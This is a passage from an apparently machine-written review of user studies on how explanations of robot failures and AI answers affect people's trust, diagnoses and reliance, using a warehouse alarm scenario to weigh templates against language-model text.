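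This partly conflicts with the idea that people check less when checking takes more time or effort. How much else participants had to do affected their checking more than how long a check took. For the warehouse, this suggests that an operator with little else to do would check aisle 6 with or without a written explanation, though an explanation could save time by showing where to look. An operator watching ten robots is more likely to skip the check and decide from the alarm and the text alone.

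### Reasons given in advance

Some explanations describe the aid in general, not the case at hand. For example, an operator might read during training that the scanner sometimes mistakes reflective surfaces for obstacles. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tested hand-written explanations of this kind. According to Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, these explanations helped maintain people's trust in an aid that made mistakes. Participants read the explanation before they started, and it was not meant to help them work out which recommendations were wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore describe it as more or less an "excuse" for the aid's errors.

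A general reason is the same for every alarm, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Any trust it creates applies equally to the aid's right and wrong answers. This added trust is useful if people distrust a good aid after seeing it fail once, but harmful if their distrust was justified.

### A scouting robot that explains itself

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (not the team that built RONAR) tested explanations that changed from case to case. Participants searched a simulated foreign town with a scouting robot. The robot entered each of eight buildings first and checked for danger with a chemical sensor, a microphone and a camera that could detect gunmen. It then reported the building as either safe or dangerous, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear before entering.

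The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it was fatally injured and had to restart the search of the whole town. Each participant completed three missions with the same robot and learned after every decision whether the robot had been right.

The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 140. Half of the six versions of the robot were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that sometimes failed to detect gunmen, so they reported some dangerous buildings as safe. About one in six of their reports was wrong. Every version gave its verdict, and some added one of two explanations:

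- **Confidence:** the robot's estimate of how likely its verdict was to be right, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."
- **Observations:** what each sensor had found. For example, the robot might report that it had detected no chemical weapons, that the camera had found no gunmen and that the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation.

A program generated these sentences from templates, filling in the probabilities and sensor readings the robot had used to reach its verdict. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile voices. The robot's confidence then fell, or its listed observations contradicted each other, so either explanation could warn the participant that a particular "safe" verdict might be wrong.

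The table shows the results for the robot with the faulty camera. Trust and understanding are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot's verdict | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Made the correct decision | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Completed the mission | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Trust in the robot's ability | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
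| Felt they understood the robot | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

Both explanations did significantly better than no explanation on every measure except how often participants followed the robot, where the differences could be due to chance. The two did not differ significantly from each other.

Following the robot every time would have given the correct decision in about 83% of cases. Participants without an explanation did worse than that, while those with one did better, so the explanations helped them to decide when to overrule the robot. The averages even allow an estimate of how often they did so. If one report in six was wrong in every group, the figures work out as follows:

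| Explanation | Wrong verdicts overruled | Right verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 22% |
| Confidence | 72% | 4% |
| Observations | 67% | 9% |

Participants overruled more of the wrong verdicts and fewer of the right ones, which is strong evidence that they used the content of the explanations. If the explanations had only made them more trusting or more suspicious, both rates would have moved in the same direction.

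Some of the "wrong" decisions may have been sensible. With a robot that sometimes missed gunmen, wearing the gear into every building would have added a minute each time but removed any risk of having to start again. The researchers counted wearing it as a mistake whenever the building turned out to be safe. But participants without an explanation clearly did not always wear it, because they completed only about half their missions.

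Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right. Participants who saw only its verdict followed it 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for those who also saw its observations and 87.8% for those who also saw its confidence. The last figure may be due to chance, but some people may also have overruled a correct verdict when the robot reported a confidence well below 100%. Explanations can improve decisions only if the aid makes mistakes or people wrongly reject its advice.

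#### Trust in the faulty robot

Participants who received explanations trusted the faulty robot almost as much as other participants trusted the perfect one, whose ratings ranged from 6.18 to 6.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that the robot deserved a higher rating when it explained itself because it was more useful, so what looks like overtrust may be justified. Their data partly support this, since these participants overruled most of the robot's errors. Trust ratings alone would not have shown whether the explanations had helped participants or only made them like the robot more.

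Participants' claims to understand the robot are more doubtful. A confidence of 78% does not explain how a robot reached its verdict, yet participants who saw only that number reported understanding the robot much better than participants who saw no number. The researchers did not test what participants actually knew. Someone with the confidence figure could decide when to wear the gear but could not have told a technician that the camera was broken. In the warehouse, an operator might need only a confidence figure to decide whether to walk to aisle 6, but would need the sensor readings to know what to bring.

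#### Which errors the experiment tested

The faulty robot's errors were all misses, so if we treat "dangerous" as an alarm, every alarm was real. Participants had to decide whether to believe "safe". Wang and colleagues use "compliance" for following either verdict, so their measure combines compliance with reliance. The warehouse operator must instead decide whether to believe an alarm, because most of the alarms are false.

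The result probably applies to false alarms too, if the explanation reveals conflicting evidence. A message that the scanner detected an obstacle and the camera didn't should make an operator doubt the alarm, just as hostile voices made participants doubt a "safe" verdict. But the consequences of doubt differ, because participants who doubted the robot could protect themselves with a minute's delay, whereas an operator who dismisses a true alarm leaves a broken robot in the aisle.

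### From fixed sentences to free text

People will probably respond to the alarm itself in much the same way whoever writes the explanation. False alarms will still slow operators down, and busy operators will still check less. It is less certain that operators would benefit from a language model's text as Wang and colleagues' participants did from the robot's sentences.

Those sentences were short, always had the same form and came directly from the robot's own calculations, so they matched its sensor readings even when its verdict about a building was wrong. A language model that condensed the same readings might write "No sign of armed people in the café" and leave out the hostile voices, much as the summary in one of REFLECT's test cases left out the closed fridge door. The text would read better, but it would lack the contradiction that allowed participants to recognise a wrong verdict.

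Fixed wording also makes it easier to learn how much to trust an explanation. For example, after a few buildings, a participant could have worked out that the robot was often wrong when its confidence was below 75%. Free text changes from one alarm to the next, so an operator would have to learn which of many phrases tend to accompany real failures. Participants also found out immediately whether each decision had been right, but a warehouse operator who dismisses an alarm may never learn why the robot stopped, especially if it starts moving again on its own.

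The checks in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues are even less like a written explanation. Each check took eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was correct. Reading two sentences about a pallet also takes a few seconds and may feel like checking, but the operator still has only the system's account of what happened. The explanation is supposed to make it easier to check the camera, but it will replace that check if busy operators accept the text instead of looking.

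Engineers could keep some of the advantages of fixed sentences by showing the important readings in a template, either beside the language model's text or instead of it. For the robot in aisle 6, the template might produce "The laser scanner detects an obstacle. The camera detects none." These sentences can't give the wrong cause because they report only the readings, and they would give the operator a reason to look for something other than a pallet.

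## Experiments on explanations of robot failures

In the scouting-robot experiment, participants had to decide whether to believe the robot's assessment. In most experiments on explanations of robot failures, by contrast, people watch a robot fail, receive an explanation, and then name the fault, choose a remedy or rate how much they trust the robot. These results apply most directly to operators who already know that a robot has failed.

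### Finding the fault

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) compared four kinds of hand-written explanation with no explanation. A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it failed for one of six reasons. The table shows what each explanation contained when something hid the object from the camera.

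| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and cause | The robot could not find the object because something hid it |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning its surroundings but could not find the object |
| Action, cause and history | The robot finished scanning its surroundings but could not find the object because something hid it |

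Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly before seeing any explanation, because they wanted novices. That left 13 to 15 people in each group. Participants watched three successful runs, diagnosed six failures without help, and then diagnosed twelve more with their group's type of explanation, or with none. The researchers measured how much each person improved.

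Explanations that included the cause improved people's diagnoses more than no explanation (p = 0.0012) or explanations without the cause (p = 0.014). The explanation "Robot could not find the object" probably added little because participants had just watched that happen. Explanations with history also did better than no explanation, but half of them also included the cause. Das and colleagues recommend the longest version, which scored highest, but report no significant advantage over the cause alone.

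The longest version also helped with failures that nobody could see, such as a software fault. In these cases, an explanation could add the most to what an operator sees on the camera feed, but the operator can't use the feed to catch a wrong explanation.

This test partly measures reading, because someone who has just read that the object is hidden can copy that answer when asked for the cause. Copying gave the right answer because every hand-written explanation was correct, so the improvement doesn't show that participants could judge whether an explanation was true.

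In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) adapted the same four types to a simulated robot that inspects a gas station. They also measured what participants believed before reading anything. Participants watched a video, chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then they read the robot's text and answered again. A control group read only a restatement of the robot's goal, such as "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B."

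The researchers analysed 238 sets of answers. The table shows how each text changed them, compared with the control text.

| Text | Correct diagnoses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | No significant change | No significant change |
| Action and history | No significant change | Increased |
| Action and cause | Increased | Increased |
| Action, cause and history | Increased | Increased |

The second row shows a risk of using a language model to explain failures. When the robot's battery ran low, the explanation with history but no cause described how the robot had set off, slowed to a stop and been unable to continue. Participants became more confident after reading it, but no more accurate. A language model that finds no cause in a log can still retell the log fluently, and operators might respond to that account as the participants did.

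Robb and colleagues describe the effect of this text on accuracy as negative, but the drop was not significant. Their results support only the claim that the text made people more confident without making them more accurate.

A true explanation can also point people to the wrong cause. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, filmed a real robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy. An experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it or put the caddy out of reach. The robot then spoke in one of three ways:

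- **Bare message:** "I could not complete my task."
- **Failed step:** the step that failed, with a reason such as "I was not able to detect screw."
- **Early warning:** the condition that would prevent the next step, announced before the robot tried it.

Each of the 186 participants watched three videos, each showing a different failure with a different type of message, and chose the cause of each failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly. The last row, calculated from the published percentages, combines the three failures.

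| Failure | Bare message | Failed step | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| All three | 39% | 45% | 73% |

When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who heard about the failed step concluded that the bin contained screws the robot could not detect, compared with 5% of those who heard the bare message. The robot had detected no screws because there were none. Similarly, an operator who reads that the robot in aisle 6 "found no free route" could easily conclude that something is blocking the aisle, even if the scanner has only registered a sheet of plastic wrap.

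Participants were also more confident in their diagnoses after hearing about the failed step (an average of 5.72 out of 7) than after the bare message (5.21). Their accuracy was only about five percentage points higher.

The early warning did best, but it differed from the other messages in both timing and content, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The content probably helped more with diagnosis, since it named the condition that participants had to identify. The robot could name that condition because LeMasurier and colleagues had added checks to its behaviour tree for conditions such as whether the caddy was within reach, and it couldn't report any condition that had no check.

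### Reading the sensors or reading a summary

None of these texts came from a language model. RONAR, which turns images, joint readings and the robot's plan into comments, is closer to the warehouse operator's screen. Wang and colleagues, the team behind RONAR, had 24 people analyse four recordings of a home robot that was supposed to put a cup in the sink. Each person used a different display for each recording:

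- the camera video
- the video with graphs of all the joint and movement readings
- the video with RONAR's key frames and the current stage of the plan
- the display with key frames, plus RONAR's comments

Every recording contained exactly one failure. Participants first typed the time they thought it had happened. The researchers then showed them the correct time, and participants wrote one or two sentences about the cause. Three robotics experts judged the answers, and a supervisor timed participants with a stopwatch. Each participant received a different one of the 24 possible pairings of four recordings with four displays.

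Participants were no more accurate with the sensor graphs than with the video alone. They apparently could not use the extra information in the graphs. A written summary is supposed to make that information usable.

It is less clear how well RONAR's comments closed the gap. Wang and colleagues claim that the full display beat the others in both accuracy and speed, but they also say it was about as accurate as plain video and took much less time. These claims are consistent only about the time saved, and some of that saving could come from the key frames, which the plain video display didn't have. The fairest test of the comments is to compare the full display with the one that had key frames but no comments, but Wang and colleagues mostly discuss the comparison with plain video.

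Even if the comments only saved time, they could be valuable to someone watching ten robots. But participants knew that each recording contained a failure and knew exactly when it had happened before they explained it. An operator would have to search a recording that might contain no failure.

### Choosing the remedy

An operator who knows the cause still has to choose what to do. LeMasurier and colleagues give the example of a robot that can't pick up a screw. If the screw is too far away, somebody has to move the bin, but if something blocks the robot's view, moving the bin may not help. They did not test this with participants. Someone who wrongly thought the robot couldn't see the screws might have adjusted the camera when the bin needed refilling.

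Das and colleagues asked participants to choose a remedy for each failure, and the benefits of explanations were weaker than for naming the fault. Participants whose explanations included the cause improved more than those given no explanation (p = 0.007), as did those whose explanations included history (p = 0.006). These results are tentative because the overall tests for cause and for history were not significant.

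The task was also easier than most repairs. Participants selected a remedy on a screen but did not have to carry it out. The researchers had chosen faults that they expected ordinary users to understand, and each fault had only one correct remedy. In the warehouse, by contrast, "the robot has stopped because of an obstacle" could require moving a pallet, cleaning a scanner or waiting for a forklift to pass.

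### Generated and hand-written text

In their second experiment, Das and colleagues replaced some of the hand-written explanations with generated ones. They trained a small neural network to turn the robot's state into a sentence, word by word. They trained it on 60 simulated runs in a kitchen and tested it on 12 failures in an office. Across ten versions of the network, an average of 81.81% of the explanations matched the correct sentence exactly.

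The researchers recruited 45 people for this experiment and again excluded those with perfect first-round scores, which left 41. One group received generated explanations, one hand-written explanations and one no explanations. The groups differed in how much they improved at identifying the fault (F(2,38) = 10.52, p = 0.0002) and the solution (F(2,37) = 3.94, p = 0.027). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them.

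| Comparison | Identifying the fault | Identifying the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text and no text | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.060 |
| Generated and hand-written text | p = 0.97 | p = 0.97 |

Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were as effective as the hand-written ones, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. For solutions, the advantage of generated text over no text also falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

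More importantly, the researchers do not report how often the network they gave participants was wrong, or what participants did when it was. They used the version that had done best on the office runs, the same runs participants had to diagnose. If participants had copied wrong answers in nearly a fifth of cases, they should have done noticeably worse than the group with hand-written text. Perhaps this version made almost no mistakes, or participants noticed them.

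The network's mistakes were also simpler than those of a modern language model. It had learned fixed sentences for six faults, and it typically erred by picking the wrong one, such as "too far away" when the object was too close to others. A language model can invent a fault that no one has listed and support it with details from the log.

People sometimes prefer explanations written by experts to those from a language model. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to explain what simulated sea vessels were doing. They showed 21 people, mostly familiar with autonomous vehicles, three explanations of the same event without revealing who or what had written them. Participants preferred a template written by experts in 70% of cases and the model's text in 15%. In most of the other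 cases they liked both equally.

Each set contained two templates and only one text from the model, which favoured the templates. Each template was chosen 35% of the time on average, so the preference for templates remains but is smaller than it first looks. Gavriilidis and colleagues had earlier found that models without this training tended to add unnecessary words, which could increase the reader's workload.

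Their other experiment tested understanding. The same participants watched videos of the vessels and answered multiple-choice questions with three options. They got 76% right when given explanations of why the vessel was acting as it was, 60% when given answers to "what if" questions, and 70% when given answers to "why not" questions. Gavriilidis and colleagues compare these scores with the 33% expected from guessing, but nobody watched the videos without explanations, so the videos alone might account for much of the difference.

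With the "why" explanations, which appeared as captions, participants correctly answered all the questions about the vessel's decisions but only 47% of those about where things were. The researchers suspect that the captions gave people too little time to take in the details. An operator may have the same problem with an explanation that appears during an urgent alarm.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model a robot's behaviour tree, its current state and any violated assumptions. It also cites a user study in which people found generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than templates. This is a second-hand report, but it is consistent with Gavriilidis and colleagues' finding that participants preferred templates. Neither result shows that templates lead to better decisions.

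### Stated trust

Explanations of failures usually make people trust a robot more. In the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, trust averaged 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the bare message, 4.08 after the failed-step message and 4.47 after the early warning. The failed-step message raised trust significantly even though it misled many people about the empty bin.

Ratings of one quality can also affect ratings of another. Participants rated the timing of the failed-step message (4.35) as more appropriate than that of the bare message (3.76), even though the robot gave both at the same point after the failure. They seem to have been more patient with a robot that gave a reason.

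Robb and colleagues found that trust was highest among people who read the longest text, which included both cause and history, and significantly higher than among those who read the restated goal or only the failed action. The researchers conclude that history increases trust if the text also includes the cause. But trust did not differ significantly between the longest text and the one with the cause alone, so the cause may account for most of the increase.

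Style can also affect ratings. In a separate part of the RONAR study, participants rated comments from several systems on a scale of 1 to 5. A language model given the raw data scored 4.13 overall and REFLECT scored 2.81, although experts had found the two about equally accurate at explaining failures. REFLECT's comments also scored much lower for naturalness. The comparison is only suggestive, because participants rated comments on just three moments, not the failure explanations the experts had judged. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ratings and usefulness in their rescue mission.

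#### When the robot also tries to fix the problem

In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied robots that explain a problem and choose another way to proceed. In one of their six stories, a user wants the groceries on the kitchen counter, but somebody else has forbidden the robot to use it, so the robot puts them on the table. They recruited 162 people online, 27 for each story, and each person judged four versions of the robot's response. The results table shows the percentage of written answers that called the robot's behaviour appropriate and the explanation helpful.

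| Robot's response | Behaviour appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and gives no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Finds an alternative and names the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Finds an alternative and explains the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Finds an alternative and explains both the problem and its choice | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust was significantly higher for all three versions in which the robot found an alternative than for the one in which it did nothing. The explanations may not have caused this difference, because people may have preferred a robot that tried to help. The last three rows give better evidence about the explanations, because the robot found an alternative in all of them. In those versions, people trusted the robot more when it explained the problem in detail than when it only named the type of problem.

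More detail also made people more willing to call the robot's behaviour appropriate. This could be useful or dangerous for an operator, depending on whether the behaviour deserved approval. Participants still used some judgement of their own. In one story, a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants considered this inappropriate in the versions with an explanation.

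Lee and colleagues then had 24 people interact with a physical robot in stories involving risks to safety, privacy or convenience. Five of the eight people who faced a safety risk felt the robot should not attempt a repair on its own. They evidently wanted the chance to decide beforehand, even if the robot explained itself afterwards.

#### Trust after a failure

Trust can recover after a failure, and an explanation may speed this up. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured trust in 38 people before and after a robot did something to damage it. One of two groups received an explanation. Trust fell significantly in both groups and then began to recover. By the end, it averaged 7.89 in the group that received an explanation, close to its earlier level, and 6.21 in the other.

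A robot can also regain trust by working properly. In the preregistered study *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot that picked up and placed objects. After each video, they bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Their confidence in the robot recovered when they saw it succeed after a failure, even though it gave no explanation or apology. Bets are closer to an operator's decisions than ratings are, because people lose money if their beliefs are wrong.

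None of these ratings separates trust in the robot from trust in the monitor or the text. An operator who trusts the monitor more will respond to more alarms, but one who trusts the robot more may dismiss them. In most of these experiments the robot reported its own failure, so participants had no separate monitor to judge. We therefore can't tell from a finding that explanations "increase trust" whether an operator would walk to aisle 6 more or less often.

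### What participants already knew

The table compares the main experiments with the situation of an operator who has just received an alarm. None of these experiments showed participants an anomaly score, so the last column gives the condition with the least information.

| Experiment | People analysed | Did they know of a failure? | False alarms | Wrong explanations | Condition with least information |
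|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, first | 70 | Yes | None | None | No explanation |
| Das and colleagues, second | 41 | Yes | None | Possible, but not counted | No explanation |
| Wang and colleagues (RONAR) | 24 | Yes | None | Possible, but not counted | Video only |
| Robb and colleagues | 238 | From the video and most of the texts | None | None | Restated goal |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | 186 | Yes | None | None, but some true ones misled | "I could not complete my task" |
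| Lee and colleagues, online | 162 | Yes, from the story | None | None | No action or explanation |
| Gavriilidis and colleagues, preferences | 21 | No failures, only events on a mission | None | None reported | None |

The bare message in the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues was the most like an ordinary alarm. But it was always true, so participants had no reason to doubt it.

These experiments therefore measure only how often people find the right cause of a real failure, and can't measure whether an explanation helps people tell real alarms from false ones. In the warehouse, only 90 of the 585 alarms are real. If an explanation raised the share of correct diagnoses from 39% to 73%, as the early warning did, the operator would identify the cause of about 65 real failures instead of 35, and somebody could bring the right tool to 30 more robots.

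The other 495 alarms are false, and we can't predict from the table how the same text would affect the operator's response to them. A system that always names a fault would name one for these robots too. If this persuaded the operator to respond to one in ten of the false alarms they would otherwise have dismissed, they could make up to 50 needless trips. The value of the text would then depend on how much a correct diagnosis saves and how much a trip costs.

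The newest language model in the table is GPT-4o, which RONAR used. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in their explanations, but they would not fill the gap in the experimental design, because participants would still know that the robot had failed.

An experimenter could adapt the before-and-after method of Robb and colleagues to test this. Participants would see an alarm with its score and decide whether to intervene, check or dismiss it. They would then read the explanation and decide again. With a realistic mixture of real and false alarms, the change between decisions would measure what the explanation adds to the score. A second group would have to see the score and explanation together, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

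## Experiments with wrong or empty explanations

Almost all the explanations in these robot experiments were right. Researchers who study other kinds of AI have deliberately shown people wrong explanations, or wrong answers with plausible reasons. Their participants answered quiz questions, judged solutions to exam problems or screened proposals for new inventions, and none of the experiments involved a robot or an alarm. The results can show how people treat a written reason when its conclusion may be wrong, but not how often an operator would make the same mistakes.

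### Reasons for wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation from ChatGPT, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and nobody told them whether they had been right. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance.

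The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of questions they got right.

| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

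In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. The researchers conclude that explanations increase reliance on both, but they report no significant difference between the two increases, so it's unclear whether the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

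When Theta was wrong, giving an explanation also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. It raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7.

Making the explanations less persuasive may not help much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. For each task, one group got no explanation, and the other three read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the eight groups had 40 people, and each person made 20 decisions.

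The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ detectably between explanation styles (p = 0.44). Style did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The neutral text produced the clearest increase. The extremely persuasive text seems to have put some people off, and they also took longer to decide after reading it.

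Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, which they had not planned to do. People who read explanations followed more of both, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. An operator who often gets no such feedback would have even less chance to notice that they were following wrong predictions.

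Experience with AI may offer some protection. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* looks at cases in which an AI disagreed with a person's first choice. People with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they switched less often and were somewhat better at telling when the AI was right. Months of work with one monitor might help more than general experience of AI.

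### Reading instead of checking

In most of these tasks, people had little to look at except the AI's text. An operator could look at the camera feed but might read the text instead.

A field experiment suggests that this can happen in real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 proposals for a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

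*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper. Recommendations without reasons improved the evaluators' decisions. With reasons, evaluators followed the recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people working alone. They were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they rejected more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The researchers believe that evaluators read the reasons instead of checking the proposals themselves.

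Wright does not report how large these effects were. The 2025 abstract says only that explanations "may increase rejection" of promising, unconventional ideas. Wright calls the evaluators experienced, but 156 of the 228 were not experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

A wrongful rejection is much like dismissing a real alarm, because each lets a busy person move on to the next case and nobody looks at the first one again. If operators behave like these evaluators, they will accept an explanation that gives a harmless cause more readily than one that sends them to aisle 6, and the first kind will be more dangerous when it is wrong.

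*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides more direct evidence about attention. Its researchers tracked participants' eyes while they decided whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. When an explanation was on the screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. Neither their acceptance of the AI's advice nor their confidence changed significantly. The explanation took attention away from the evidence, but the experiment doesn't show that this worsened their decisions.

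#### Sources

One remedy is to link the text to evidence that people can check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. With an explanation beside the links, participants accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one in all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open more links.

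Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on questions where they opened a link, compared with 1.08 minutes on questions where they did not. An extra minute for each of the warehouse detector's 585 alarms would add up to nearly ten hours. Under time pressure, operators would probably leave most links closed, and some might trust the text more just because it had links. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible.

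For a robot alarm, it would make more sense to show the relevant camera image next to the text, so operators don't have to click. The image also has to come from a source other than the sensor that caused the error. A link to the scanner's log would have shown operators the same false detection of a pallet.

### Arguments for and against

The explanations described so far give only reasons for the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge better if they also read reasons against it.

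They recruited 125 high-school graduates online, who knew enough maths and science to follow a solution but usually not enough to find one. Each judged eight solutions to problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. A language model called DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, and half of them were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 people saw one of the following:

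- the answer only
- R1's reasoning trace, which is the working it writes out before it answers
- a summary of the trace
- an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
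| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Their figures only partly support this. The trace increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but each acceptance rate comes from roughly 100 judgements and could easily be off by 10 points.

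The evidence for two-sided arguments is better, though still modest. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided argument as with a two-sided one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). The difference between the two-sided argument and the answer alone was not significant for wrong answers, but it was for judgements overall (p = 0.032).

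The researchers also claim that arguments for and against an answer were the only kind of explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who read the reasoning trace made just as many correct judgements. Trace readers were better at judging right answers, while people who read the arguments for and against were better at judging wrong ones.

Whether the two-sided text or the trace is better for alarms depends on how often the alarms are right and how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless trip. If operators responded to the 585 warehouse alarms at the rates in the table, the two-sided text would save about 35 needless trips compared with the trace but cause about 7 more missed failures. This is worthwhile only if a missed failure is less than about five times as bad as a needless trip.

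Participants liked the one-sided argument best. In 83.0% of cases, they said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for both sides and 56.5% for the trace. But another model had written the argument after R1 had answered, so it could not have shown how R1 reached its answer. A company that chose its failure explanations by asking operators which they found helpful could end up with the kind that led to the most mistakes when the AI was wrong.

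An operator facing an alarm would rarely have time to read the two-sided texts in this experiment. The prompt allowed up to 250 words for each side, and most people would take about two minutes to read both at full length. A shorter version might work, but nobody has shown that it would have the same effect.

Arguments against an answer can also be empty. In one example, R1 had solved a problem correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting to divide by two. Similarly, a warning that "the scanner may have misread a reflective surface" would fit almost any alarm, so operators would soon learn to skip it. "The camera shows an empty aisle" is more useful because it applies only to some alarms.

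### Right answers with wrong reasons

A bad explanation can also make people reject something true. For example, an operator might dismiss a real alarm because the pallet named as its cause isn't there.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, studied misleading explanations with 22 master's students in AI. The students solved 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated version of ChatGPT. It gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, but its explanations for six of those were misleading. In one puzzle, it correctly picked "flowers" as the odd one out in a list, but said the other words were colours when they were names of flowers.

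Students did significantly worse when the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001), even though the AI's answer was right with both kinds of explanation. Their confidence did not differ significantly, so they apparently didn't notice the problem. The study is small, and the two kinds of explanation seem to have come with different puzzles, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder.

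Showing on the screen that the alarm comes from the detector and the stated cause from a language model could make it easier for operators to doubt the cause without doubting the alarm.

#### Visible contradictions

Readers can sometimes tell that an explanation is wrong because it contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, ChatGPT claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

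Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). Without any explanation, they accepted about 73%. Contradictions removed the persuasive effect of the explanation, but participants still accepted most of these answers. All of these results come from three questions, and the contradictions arose by chance, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

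Contradictions within an explanation suit an urgent alarm better than links do, because the operator can notice them without opening anything. But they help only if the operator reads the whole explanation and the language model hasn't left out the reading that doesn't fit. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often without being better at finding the cause, which would give operators fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

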